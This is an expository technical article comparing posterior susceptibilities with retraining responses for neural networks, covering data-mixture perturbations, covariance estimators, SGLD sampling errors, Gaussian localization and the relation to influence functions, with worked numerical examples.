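# Static posterior susceptibility and the response of retraining to altered data

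## Two questions about a change in the training data

Static posterior susceptibility and the retraining response both measure how a neural network depends on its training data by considering a small change in that data. The susceptibility is the rate at which an average over a probability distribution on the network's possible parameter values shifts as the data change. The retraining response is the difference between the original network and one trained again on the changed data. The two measures nearly agree in some simple statistical models, but they are not guaranteed to do so in a deep network.

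Suppose a team has trained a language model on a mix of web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and is considering adding slightly more code. Code is usually a small part of such mixes. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of language models trained on the open Dolma 3 corpus, lists it at 6.89 percent. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later, smaller stage of training in which code from the same collection, StackEdu, makes up 10.0 percent of 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the team raises the share of code from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, how much better does the model get at completing a Python function? Does it get worse at anything else?

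### Networks, training and seeds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights w. The loss on a training example z, written ℓ_z(w), is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the actual next token. The loss is near zero when the network confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average loss over the n examples in a training set, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the distribution q from which the examples come. We can't compute L(w) exactly because we don't have all of q.

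Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and a run takes many steps.

The gradient measures the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, H, measures its curvature. H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and its entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. At the bottom of a smooth bowl, the loss curves upward in every direction, so H has an inverse. The loss of a neural network generally doesn't have this shape. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), a primer on the theory, treats a Hessian without an inverse as the generic case, in which the loss has no curvature in some directions and a small move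 along them hardly changes it.

A basin is a region of weight space from which gradient descent leads to the same minimum, or to the same connected set of minima. A large network has many basins, and which one a training run ends up in depends partly on chance.

Chance enters through the seed, meaning all the random choices in a training run. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three of them: the initial weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Different seeds give different networks even on identical data. For language models, *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that changing only the initial weights or only the data order is enough to produce distinguishable output. So if the team trains its model twice on the old mix, with no code added,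 the two copies will differ somewhat in their Python.

### Putting slightly more code in the mix

Let q be the original mix and q′ a distribution consisting only of code. The data perturbation is the mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

where h is a number between 0 and 1. At h = 0 the data are unchanged, and at h = 1 the model trains on nothing but code. With h = 0.01, the share of code becomes 0.99 × 10 percent plus 1 percent, which is 10.9 percent. Every other source loses one percent of its former share, since the shares have to add up to one. An effect that looks like the result of more code may therefore owe something to having less of everything else.

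Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used this kind of mixture to define susceptibilities for neural networks. One of their examples shifts the Pile, a public text collection, toward code from GitHub. For any fixed weights w, the loss on q_h is (1 − h) times the loss on q plus h times the loss on q′. The loss therefore changes by ΔL(w) per unit of h, where ΔL(w) is the loss of those weights on code minus their loss on the original mix.

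A real training set is a fixed, finite list of examples, so we can't move it continuously from one distribution to another, but we can multiply each example's loss by a number ρ_j, its example weight (not to be confused with the network's weights). Every ρ_j starts at 1. If a tenth of the examples are code, then setting ρ_j = 1 + 9h for code and ρ_j = 1 − h for everything else reproduces the mixture exactly. At h = 0.01, each code example counts 1.09 times and each other example 0.99 times, so code makes up 10.9 percent of the total weight.

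The same construction works for a single example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, write the path toward example m as ρ_j(h) = (1 − h) + nhδ_jm, where δ_jm is 1 if j = m and 0 otherwise. Example m gains weight, all the others lose a little, and the total stays at n. To include new data, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give weight zero to any example in the pool that is absent from the training set, so the weight of code that the team has collected but not yet used starts at zero and rises with h. For removal, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gradually lower an example's weight until it has dropped out of the loss. The derivative at h = 0 describes only the beginning of such a path, so it may poorly predict the effect of a large step such as deleting a whole data source.

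### A posterior over weights

An observable φ is any number computed from a network's weights w. In the example, let φ(w) be the loss on a fixed set of Python functions kept out of training, so a lower φ means the network is better at Python.

A posterior is a probability distribution over weights that favours low loss. Its density at w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w)) × prior(w).

The prior describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data come in. The sample size is n, and the researcher chooses the inverse temperature β. Their product, nβ, controls how strongly the posterior penalizes loss. If two settings of the weights are equally plausible under the prior and their losses differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss has about 2.7 times the posterior density of the other when nβ = 100, and about 22,000 times when nβ = 1,000. The larger nβ is, the more the posterior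 concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss.

The formula gives the population posterior when it uses L and the empirical posterior when it uses L_n. At β = 1, the empirical posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior given the training set. Elliott and Murfet define susceptibilities with the population posterior because a data distribution can change smoothly with h, then estimate them with the empirical posterior because a computer can work only with that one.

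A trained network is a single point in weight space, w*, where a particular training run stopped. The posterior instead assigns a density to every point, and its formula doesn't include the learning rate, the order of examples or the number of steps. The average of an observable φ over the posterior, written ⟨φ⟩, generally differs from φ(w*). For example, if w* is an exact minimum of the loss, averaging over the weights around it can only raise the loss. But training usually doesn't end at an exact minimum.

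*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing a sample from a distribution over final weights, with one draw for each seed. That distribution, which one could mistake for the posterior, depends on the optimizer, the starting weights and the length of the run. It might resemble a posterior in some cases, but this would need an argument.

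Most neural-network work uses a localized posterior, centred on a given trained network. Baker and colleagues use one because they are interested in specific networks rather than an ensemble drawn from the full posterior, and because sampling from the full posterior is computationally infeasible. They replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*, so that the density falls off as exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2), where γ sets the strength of the penalty on distance. This keeps the localized posterior close to the solution that training found, whereas the full posterior may spread over many basins. The outcome of the original run therefore enters the calculation as a fixed centre.

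Wang and colleagues give two reasons for averaging φ over weights near w* instead of measuring only φ(w*). First, they argue that the way a network computes its answers shows up in the shape of the loss around w*, and that an average over nearby weights is sensitive to that shape, unlike the single value φ(w*). The second reason is practical, as posterior averages can be differentiated with respect to the data.

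### The two derivatives

⟨φ⟩_h denotes the average of φ over the posterior built from q_h. The training procedure A takes q_h and a seed s and returns the trained network A(q_h, s). E_s denotes an average over seeds.

| Quantity | Derivative, taken at h = 0 | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior response | d⟨φ⟩_h / dh | How fast the average Python loss over a cloud of weights shifts as code increases |
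| Retraining response, one seed | dφ(A(q_h, s)) / dh | How fast the Python loss of one network shifts when the same run is repeated with more code |
| Retraining response, averaged | dE_s[φ(A(q_h, s))] / dh | How fast the typical Python loss shifts over many runs |

The susceptibility χ is the posterior response divided by nβ, and it equals minus the covariance of φ with ΔL. Comparing χ with the result of retraining requires multiplying it by nβ first, so that both are on the same scale.

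In the posterior response, the prior, n and β stay fixed, and for a localized posterior so do w* and γ. Only the probabilities of the weight settings change. When code is added, settings that do well on code, compared with how they do on the mix as a whole, become more probable, and the rest become less probable. The response is called "static" because the calculation involves no training steps. It compares two settled distributions and leaves out whatever might happen in between. Because the Gaussian stays centred on the old w*, a localized posterior also gives little information about a run that would have gone to a distant basin if it had seen more code from the beginning.

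The retraining response holds fixed the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of steps and, in the single-seed version, the seed. The weights are free to change. The extra code alters the first gradient slightly, so the second step begins from slightly different weights, and the differences may die out or grow over the rest of the run. The outcome can therefore depend on the course of training as well as on the final loss function. It can also depend on the starting weights. Bae and colleagues distinguish a cold start, which uses fresh random weights, from a warm start, which uses the weights already trained. Given enough time, both reach the same minimum if the loss has only one, but they may reach different minima if it has many. The definition of a retraining response is therefore incomplete without the choice of start.

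Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, draws much the same contrast for a different intervention, a change to the optimizer. A susceptibility describes an expectation around the current weights, whereas Truong studies what a network does when training continues.

Fixing the seed is difficult if the team inserts new documents into the data stream, because every later batch shifts and "the same order" no longer has a clear meaning. Reweighting avoids this problem because the same examples arrive in the same batches and only their multipliers differ. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the network's initial weights and the data order in this way, so the final network is a definite function of the example weights. The single-seed derivative then describes this particular model, while the average over seeds describes the training procedure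 in general. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) represents the output of one run as the seed average plus training noise.

A single-seed derivative may also fail to exist. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training routines are not smooth in the example weights, so a tiny increase in h can make the output jump. The seed average can still change smoothly if different seeds jump at different values of h. The slope of the average then includes the jumps, which an average of single-seed slopes would miss. But extra code could make the results of training more variable without changing their average, which is one reason Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer to study the whole distribution of outcomes.

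### Who wants to know

Researchers who want to understand a network's internal structure ask how the posterior would respond to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ask how a set of structural measurements would change if the data moved slightly toward another distribution. Baker and colleagues use observables tied to single components of a network, such as one attention head (a unit that passes information between positions in the text), and compare how the components respond to code, legal text and so on. They imagine the change in data to learn about the network, much as a physicist applies a weak magnetic field to learn about a material, and don't plan to train on more code. A component that responds strongly to code is probably involved in how the model handles code.

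People who decide what data to add or remove want to know how retraining on the altered data would change the model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) observes that the proportions of the data sources substantially affect a language model's performance. Finding good proportions by trial and error is expensive. A team choosing them wants to know φ for the model it is about to build, so the seed-averaged response is the relevant one if the team will start from a fresh seed. The single-seed response is more useful to someone investigating why an existing model reproduces a bug from a particular code repository. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of reweighting data from gradients and the inverse Hessian, became popular largely because they are meant to give an answer without another training run.

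Some work needs both quantities. Wang and colleagues use susceptibilities to choose new example weights for a model that scores answers, then retrain it on the reweighted data. The susceptibilities give a direction for changing the data, but Wang and colleagues treat the claim that retraining will find the solution they want as still to be tested.

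## How the posterior response is calculated

The posterior response is a derivative that compares the posterior for the original data with the posterior for slightly altered data. It equals a covariance under the original posterior, so a researcher can estimate it using only networks sampled from that posterior.

### From a derivative to a covariance

With ΔL(w) as the loss on q′ minus the loss on q, the loss on the mixture q_h is L(w) + hΔL(w). The average of φ over the posterior built from q_h is then a ratio of two integrals:

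⟨φ⟩_h = N(h) / Z(h), where

N(h) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]) prior(w) dw,

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]) prior(w) dw.

Dividing by Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the exponential depends on h, and differentiating it brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w). At h = 0 this gives N′/Z = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. By the quotient rule,

d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ Cov[φ, ΔL].

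The covariance is positive when φ and ΔL tend to rise and fall together across the posterior. If φ is the loss on Python functions and q′ is code, weights with an unusually low Python loss probably also have a low loss on code compared with the rest of the mix. The covariance is then positive and the response negative, so adding code lowers the average Python loss.

The derivation doesn't assume that the posterior is concentrated around a single minimum or that the Hessian is invertible. Elliott and Murfet describe the identity as a case of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a result in physics that relates a system's response to a weak force to its fluctuations when no force acts. Statisticians found the identity independently, and Elliott and Murfet cite Paul Gustafson's 1996 work on the sensitivity of posterior averages.

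Dividing the posterior response by nβ gives the susceptibility, χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL], which still depends on nβ through the covariance. When the loss has a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, the covariance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nβ), so χ goes to zero as nβ grows while the posterior response approaches a fixed value. For example, a χ of 0.001 at nβ = 1,000 and a χ of 0.033 at nβ = 30 correspond to about the same change per unit of h.

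Published numbers may need a further conversion. In their experiments, Baker and colleagues define ΔL as the loss on a mixture containing 10 percent q′ minus the loss on the original data, without dividing by 0.1. They use nβ = 30, so the posterior response of an ordinary observable is 30/0.1 = 300 times the susceptibility computed this way.

### Reweighting the samples

Suppose a researcher has drawn settings of the weights w_1, …, w_r from the original posterior. Changing the data from q to q_h multiplies the density at each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), apart from a constant that is the same everywhere. So the researcher can keep the old samples and count each of them more or less heavily:

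⟨φ⟩_h ≈ Σ_t φ(w_t) exp(−nβhΔL(w_t)) / Σ_t exp(−nβhΔL(w_t)).

For example, three samples might have Python losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and ΔL values of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, with nβ = 100. The covariance between the loss and ΔL is 0.0033, so the formula gives a response of −0.33 per unit of h. At h = 0.01, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0033 from the average loss of 1.1, and reweighting the three samples exactly gives the same answer to four decimal places.

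At h = 0.5, exact reweighting gives an average loss of 1.009, because nearly all the weight has moved to the best sample. The linear formula gives 0.933, which is lower than the loss of any sample.

Reweighting doesn't change the samples, so it can't reveal a kind of network that they don't include. But q′ enters the calculation only through ΔL, so one set of samples is enough to study code, legal text and any other source.

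### One example at a time

If q′ consists of a single example z, then ΔL is ℓ_z − L, and the susceptibility is

χ_z(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L].

For any other q′, ΔL is the average of ℓ_z − L over examples z drawn from q′. A covariance with an average is the average of the covariances, so

χ(φ; q′) = the average of χ_z(φ) over z drawn from q′.

The predicted effect of adding more code is the average of χ_z over code examples, and the predicted effect of adding more legal text is the average over legal examples. The average over the original distribution q is zero because mixing q with more of itself leaves the distribution unchanged.

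The same algebra works for a fixed training set. Raising the weight ρ_i of one example alone changes the average of φ over the empirical posterior at the rate −β Cov[φ, ℓ_i]. On the path toward a single example m, which keeps the total weight at n, the total rate is −nβ Cov[φ, ℓ_m − L_n]. Subtracting L_n accounts for the weight the other examples lose. Elliott and Murfet point out that this result is exact for a finite training set. The empirical covariance is therefore meaningful in its own right, whether or not it is close to the population value.

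The altered distribution doesn't have to be a mixture. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) train a transformer on square lattices in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Here h is a physical parameter that controls how often a site is occupied. For data without such a parameter, they create one by making q_h(x) proportional to q(x)exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is some measurable feature of an example x.

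Differentiating that distribution shows that ΔL(w) is the covariance, over the data, of ψ(x) with the loss on x. The susceptibility is then minus the covariance, over the weights, of φ with ΔL(w). A team without a separate collection of code could let ψ count the curly brackets in a document and estimate how the model would respond to slightly more of them.

### Losses as observables

The simplest observable is the loss on some example j. At β = 1, its average responds to extra weight on training example i at the rate −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j]. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Bayesian influence function and estimates it for individual trained networks, including language models with billions of weights. Covariance is symmetric, so if both examples are in the training set, extra weight on i changes the average loss on j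 at the same rate as extra weight on j changes the average loss on i.

For a language model, the calculation also works token by token. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on "She" and its French equivalent "elle", and between those on "3" and "three". They report correlations because tokens whose losses vary a lot would otherwise dominate the list. But a correlation discards the scale, so it can't give the size of the change in loss.

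### Components as observables

To measure the response of one component C, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues call the component's weights v and all the others u, and define

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*)[L(w) − L(w*)],

where w* = (u*, v*) are the trained weights. The Dirac delta δ(u − u*) is zero unless u has its trained values. What remains is the rise in the loss on the whole data distribution when only the component's weights move.

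If a token's susceptibility, measured relative to the head's average over tokens, is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less probable. Baker and colleagues then describe the head as "expressing" the token, since the trained head seems to help predict it. If the value is positive, such changes tend to make the token more probable, and they describe the head as suppressing it.

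The method was tested on a transformer with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on part of the Pile. A susceptibility was computed for every head on each of 20,000 tokens sampled from each of several datasets. The results were then analyzed with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. A single pattern explained 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second, and it was nearly the same for all heads. Word endings tended to have positive values, and word starts and spaces negative ones.

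The next pattern explained only 1.8 percent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, but it separated the heads in the model's "induction circuit" from its other heads. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared earlier in a text, they raise the probability of "Art" after the next "Prior". Earlier work had already identified these heads, so Baker and colleagues could compare their results with it. The small share of variance is a reason for caution, but the same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

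The susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in a token's loss after a head was ablated (disabled). Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. It also means that ablation doesn't confirm the susceptibilities token by token.

φ_C is awkward to compare with retraining partly because of its scale. Elliott and Murfet show that the full susceptibility contains a factor equal to the posterior density of the slice where u = u*. Researchers omit this factor instead of estimating it, then put each head's values on a common scale. This preserves the pattern across tokens but not the absolute size of the response.

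The other difficulty is that retraining changes u as well as v. Once u differs from u*, φ_C no longer gives a useful number for the network, so the retraining response of φ_C is not clearly defined. Testing a prediction about an attention head would require a different measurement of that head in the retrained model. The loss on a set of Python functions avoids this problem because it can be computed for both networks.

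The component observable also has zero gradient at w* when w* is a minimum. Its susceptibility therefore depends on finer features of the loss than the gradients and Hessian used in an ordinary influence function.

### Sampling around a trained network

The covariance formula requires samples from a posterior. In practice researchers use the localized posterior, with its Gaussian penalty of strength γ, and build it from the training loss L_n:

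p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Nobody can sample from this exactly, so they draw approximate samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starting from the trained network and repeating the update

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + η_t.

L_m is the loss on a random batch of m training examples, ε is the step size, and η_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in each coordinate. The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward w*, and the noise keeps them from settling at one point. If the steps are small enough and the chain runs long enough, it should visit each region roughly in proportion to its density.

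At each draw the program records φ and ΔL, and at the end it computes

χ̂ = −[(1/r)Σφ(w_t)ΔL(w_t) − (1/r)Σφ(w_t) × (1/r)ΣΔL(w_t)].

SGLD resembles training, but here it uses gradients from the original data only. The program uses the altered data only to evaluate ΔL, so they do not affect the chain's path. For a component observable, researchers run one chain that updates only the component's weights and another that updates all the weights.

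Sampling avoids inverting a Hessian, but it is expensive. Baker and colleagues report spending around $2,000 to analyse every attention head in one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and around $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. The cost rises with the number of components because each needs its own draws. Kreer and colleagues can use the same draws for all their loss observables, but they must evaluate every training and query example at every draw.

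### Errors from SGLD

A constant step size introduces an error that remains however long the chain runs. We can calculate the error in a direction where the loss is flat, because only the penalty and the noise affect the chain there. The correct variance is 1/γ, but the update above gives 1/[γ(1 − εγ/4)]. Baker and colleagues use γ = 300 and ε = 0.001, which makes the variance about 8 percent too large.

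The error is larger where the loss curves sharply. With their nβ of 30, the variance in a direction of curvature 50 is 82 percent too large, and the updates diverge above a curvature of about 123. These figures assume a quadratic loss and ignore batch randomness, which increases the variance further.

Smaller steps reduce this error but make successive draws more alike. Even at Baker and colleagues' step size, successive draws in a flat direction have a correlation of 0.85. For estimating a covariance, 200 such draws are about as informative as 32 independent ones. Four chains are equivalent to about 130 independent draws, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 for a correlation near zero. A correlation smaller than that would be hard to distinguish from noise.

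The chain may also fail to explore the local posterior properly. Kreer and colleagues note that the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold for deep networks, whose losses have many flat directions. In their image-classification tests, agreement with retraining was stable across many settings as long as the chain had settled, but in a language model it was sensitive to those settings.

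Better sampling would reduce some of these errors, but it wouldn't determine which γ and β to use, because both are part of the definition of the local posterior. Two researchers who choose different values may both sample perfectly and still get different responses, since they are sampling from different posteriors.

### From the training set to the population

The estimator uses the training loss in place of the population loss, both in the posterior and in ΔL. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, a companion to their primer, prove that the resulting error disappears in a certain limit. For a broad class of observables and perturbations,

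Cov_empirical[φ_n, ΔL_n] − Cov_population[φ, ΔL] → 0

in probability as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. The subscript n marks quantities computed from the training set. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the average error also goes to zero. For component observables the theorem concerns the version without the unknown scale factor.

The theorem covers models whose Hessian has no inverse, for which the usual influence function isn't defined. It still requires that the space of weights be bounded and closed, that the loss be an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series near every point), and that the losses satisfy conditions that limit their random variation.

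The proof writes the covariance as an average over pairs of data points and compares the empirical and population versions pair by pair. Each comparison includes the random difference between the training set and the population, multiplied by √β, so β has to go to zero. nβ also has to go to infinity so that both posteriors concentrate on the weights with the lowest loss. Setting β = 1/ln n satisfies both requirements, and for a million examples it gives β ≈ 0.07 and nβ ≈ 72,000. The theorem does not cover the ordinary Bayesian posterior, where β is fixed at 1.

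Experiments use far smaller values, often nβ = 30. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to judge how accurate an estimate is at that value. It also assumes a fixed prior, but the Gaussian in the localized posterior is centred on weights that depend on the training data.

There is another gap in converting χ back to the posterior response. At a minimum with an invertible Hessian, both covariances shrink like 1/(nβ), so their difference would go to zero even if one were always twice the other. Multiplying that difference by nβ could leave a substantial error. The proof tracks how fast some of the underlying averages shrink, so a stronger result may be possible, but the stated limit doesn't provide it.

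Elliott and Murfet assume exact posterior samples, setting aside the errors from SGLD, and make no claim about retraining. Their theorem connects two posterior covariances. Showing that either covariance predicts the outcome of a new training run would require a separate argument.

### What the Gaussian penalty does

The penalty can change the answer a great deal, even when the sampling is perfect. Suppose the loss near w* is exactly quadratic,

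L(w) = L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

and that φ and ΔL are close to linear over the region the samples cover. The exponent of the localized posterior is then −½(w − w*)ᵀ(nβH + γI)(w − w*), where I is the identity matrix. This is a Gaussian with covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹. The covariance of two linear functions comes from placing their gradients on either side of this matrix:

Cov[φ, ΔL] = ∇φᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹∇ΔL.

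Multiplying by −nβ gives the posterior response,

−∇φᵀ(H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹∇ΔL.

Kreer and colleagues derive the same expression with the losses summed instead of averaged. When γ = 0 and H is invertible, it becomes the usual inverse-Hessian formula for an influence function. When γ > 0, the factor for a direction with curvature λ is 1/(λ + γ/nβ) instead of 1/λ.

| Curvature λ | No penalty | γ/nβ = 0.1 | γ/nβ = 10 |
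|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 0.1 |

When γ/nβ is 0.1, the penalty hardly changes the factor for a direction of curvature 10, but it reduces the factor for a direction of curvature 0.01 from 100 to 9.1. In a flat direction, where the inverse-Hessian formula is undefined, the factor is 10 and is set entirely by the penalty.

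Experiments often use a much stronger penalty than this. The ratio γ/nβ is 10 in Baker and colleagues' experiments and ranges from 3.5 to 100 in Kreer and colleagues'. At 10, every direction with a curvature well below 10 has a factor close to 0.1. If most of the relevant directions are that flat, the response is roughly −0.1 × ∇φᵀ∇ΔL. The curvature of the loss then has almost no effect on the estimate, which contains little more information than a comparison of two gradients.

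The linear approximation may be too simple. If φ and ΔL both curve, the covariance has an additional term involving their Hessians. This term's contribution to the response shrinks as nβ grows, but it adds up over all the directions in weight space. With millions of directions and nβ = 30, we can't assume it is negligible.

The penalty has such a large effect on flat directions because its centre stays at the old w* when the data change. In the quadratic example without a penalty, the minimum moves by −hH⁻¹∇ΔL to first order. With the penalty, the centre of the posterior moves by −h(H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹∇ΔL. In a direction of curvature 0.01 with γ/nβ = 0.1, the posterior's centre moves about 9 percent of the way to the new minimum.

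If the Gaussian moved with the minimum, the centre would move the whole distance and the factor would again be 100. Researchers could in principle define the local posterior that way, but they would need to find the new minimum, and avoiding that calculation is much of the reason for using the old posterior.

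## When influence functions, posteriors and retraining agree

For a small enough change in the data, the slope and curvature of the loss at the old minimum determine how the minimum moves. The influence function uses them to estimate the effect of retraining without searching for the new minimum. Under fairly strict conditions, the influence function equals the retraining response, and the posterior response approaches the same value as nβ grows.

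### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has reached a minimum w* of the loss L, where the gradient is zero. The loss on the mixture q_h is L + hΔL, so its minimum w_h satisfies

∇L(w_h) + h∇ΔL(w_h) = 0.

This holds for every small h, so the derivative of the left side with respect to h must also be zero. At h = 0 that gives

H (dw_h/dh) + ∇ΔL(w*) = 0, and therefore dw_h/dh = −H⁻¹∇ΔL(w*).

By the chain rule, the observable changes at the rate

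dφ(w_h)/dh = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL.

Every quantity on the right is evaluated at the old weights, w*. Since ∇L is zero there, ∇ΔL is the gradient of the loss on q′. If q′ is code, the extra code moves the weights against that gradient. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the size of the move in each direction, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The dot product with ∇φ then gives the change in the Python loss.

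Deleting one example m from a training set of n corresponds to h ≈ −1/n. The predicted change in φ is then (1/n)∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_m, with H computed from the training loss.

The derivation assumes that w_h exists and moves smoothly. The implicit function theorem guarantees this near w* if H is invertible and the loss has continuous second derivatives. Kreer and colleagues point out that the result is local to the chosen w*. A second minimum would have its own Hessian and influence function, and the formula doesn't predict which minimum a new training run would reach.

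### From robust statistics to machine learning

Statisticians used this derivative long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treated an estimator as a function of the data distribution and studied its first derivative. The simplest case is the mean μ, which minimizes the average of (w − x)²/2. Here H = 1 and the gradient for a new observation x is μ − x, so adding a little weight at x moves the mean at the rate x − μ. A single extreme observation can therefore move the mean arbitrarily far. Hampel also covered estimators such as the trimmed mean, which limits this effect by discarding extreme values.

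Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, considered both single points and groups. The data sets were small, and one regression fitted 10 parameters to 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to image classifiers with thousands of weights.

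In linear regression we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, give the standard result. If example i has features x_i and prediction error e_i, and H is the Hessian of the summed loss, deleting the example moves the weights by exactly

(H − x_ix_iᵀ)⁻¹x_ie_i.

The influence function estimates the shift as H⁻¹x_ie_i, which leaves out the deletion's effect on the curvature. The exact shift is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i). The quantity x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i is the example's leverage, which is high when few other examples resemble it. In an ordinary regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With 24 observations and 10 parameters, that is 0.42, where the true shift is 1.7 times the estimate. With 55,000 observations and 10 parameters, the average error is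 about 0.02 percent.

Nickl and colleagues also derive the exact shift from the Bayesian posterior. For linear regression this posterior is Gaussian, and dividing it by the likelihood of example i gives the posterior without that example. The mean of the new posterior is the new least-squares fit, so in this model the posterior mean and the retrained weights agree even when an example is removed entirely.

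### The posterior near a single minimum

For an exactly quadratic loss and linear φ and ΔL, the covariance formula with γ = 0 gives −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL, the same expression as above. Most losses are only roughly quadratic. For these, the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on w* with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ).

The approximation improves as nβ grows because the posterior shrinks toward w*. Its typical distance from w* in any direction is proportional to 1/√(nβ). At that distance the quadratic part of nβL is of order 1, while the cubic part is of order 1/√(nβ). The cubic part also has opposite signs on the two sides of w*, so its leading contribution to the covariance cancels. Elliott and Murfet show that when the loss has one minimum, with an invertible Hessian,

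posterior response = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL + O(1/(nβ)).

The last term stands for a correction that shrinks at least as fast as 1/(nβ). Part of it comes from the curvature of φ and ΔL. In the expansion by Kreer and colleagues, converted to an average loss, this part is

−(1/(2nβ)) tr(H_φH⁻¹H_ΔLH⁻¹),

where H_φ and H_ΔL are the Hessians of φ and ΔL, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It arises because new data can change the spread of the posterior as well as its centre. If extra code makes the loss steeper around w*, the cloud of weights tightens, and the average of a curved observable changes even if the centre stays put. A single retrained network has no spread, so retraining doesn't show this effect. The cubic part of the loss contributes to the correction too, as does the prior.

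For some observables, the correction is the entire posterior response. For example, the overall loss L has zero gradient at w*, so its influence function is zero and retraining to the new minimum changes L only at second order in h. The posterior response of L can still be nonzero at any finite nβ, so it is a poor guide to the first-order effect of retraining.

### One weight, worked in full

Consider a model with a single weight w, whose loss is w²/2 on q and (w − 1)²/2 on q′. Let the observable be w itself. Then ΔL = ½ − w, and the loss on the mixture is

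w²/2 + h(½ − w) = (w − h)²/2 + a constant.

The minimum is at h, so a fully retrained model responds at the rate 1. With H = 1, ∇φ = 1 and ∇ΔL = −1, the influence function gives the same rate, −1 × 1 × (−1) = 1.

With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean h and variance 1/(nβ), so the posterior response is also 1. The covariance formula gives −nβ Cov[w, ½ − w] = nβ Var[w] = 1. The correction is zero because the loss is quadratic and both φ and ΔL are linear.

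Now suppose that training stops early. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and here it follows dw/dt = −(w − h). After a time T from a fixed start w_0, the weight is

w(T) = h + (w_0 − h)e^(−T),

and its derivative with respect to h is 1 − e^(−T). The response is 0.63 at T = 1, 0.95 at T = 3 and 0.993 at T = 5, and it tends to 1. In this example w_0 affects where the run ends but has no effect on the response.

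If the loss on q has curvature λ instead of 1 and ΔL keeps the same slope, the response becomes (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) derives the same factor for stochastic gradient descent, with T equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. The paper notes that this factor resembles 1/(λ + 1/T), which is the factor for a posterior with a Gaussian penalty of γ/nβ = 1/T.

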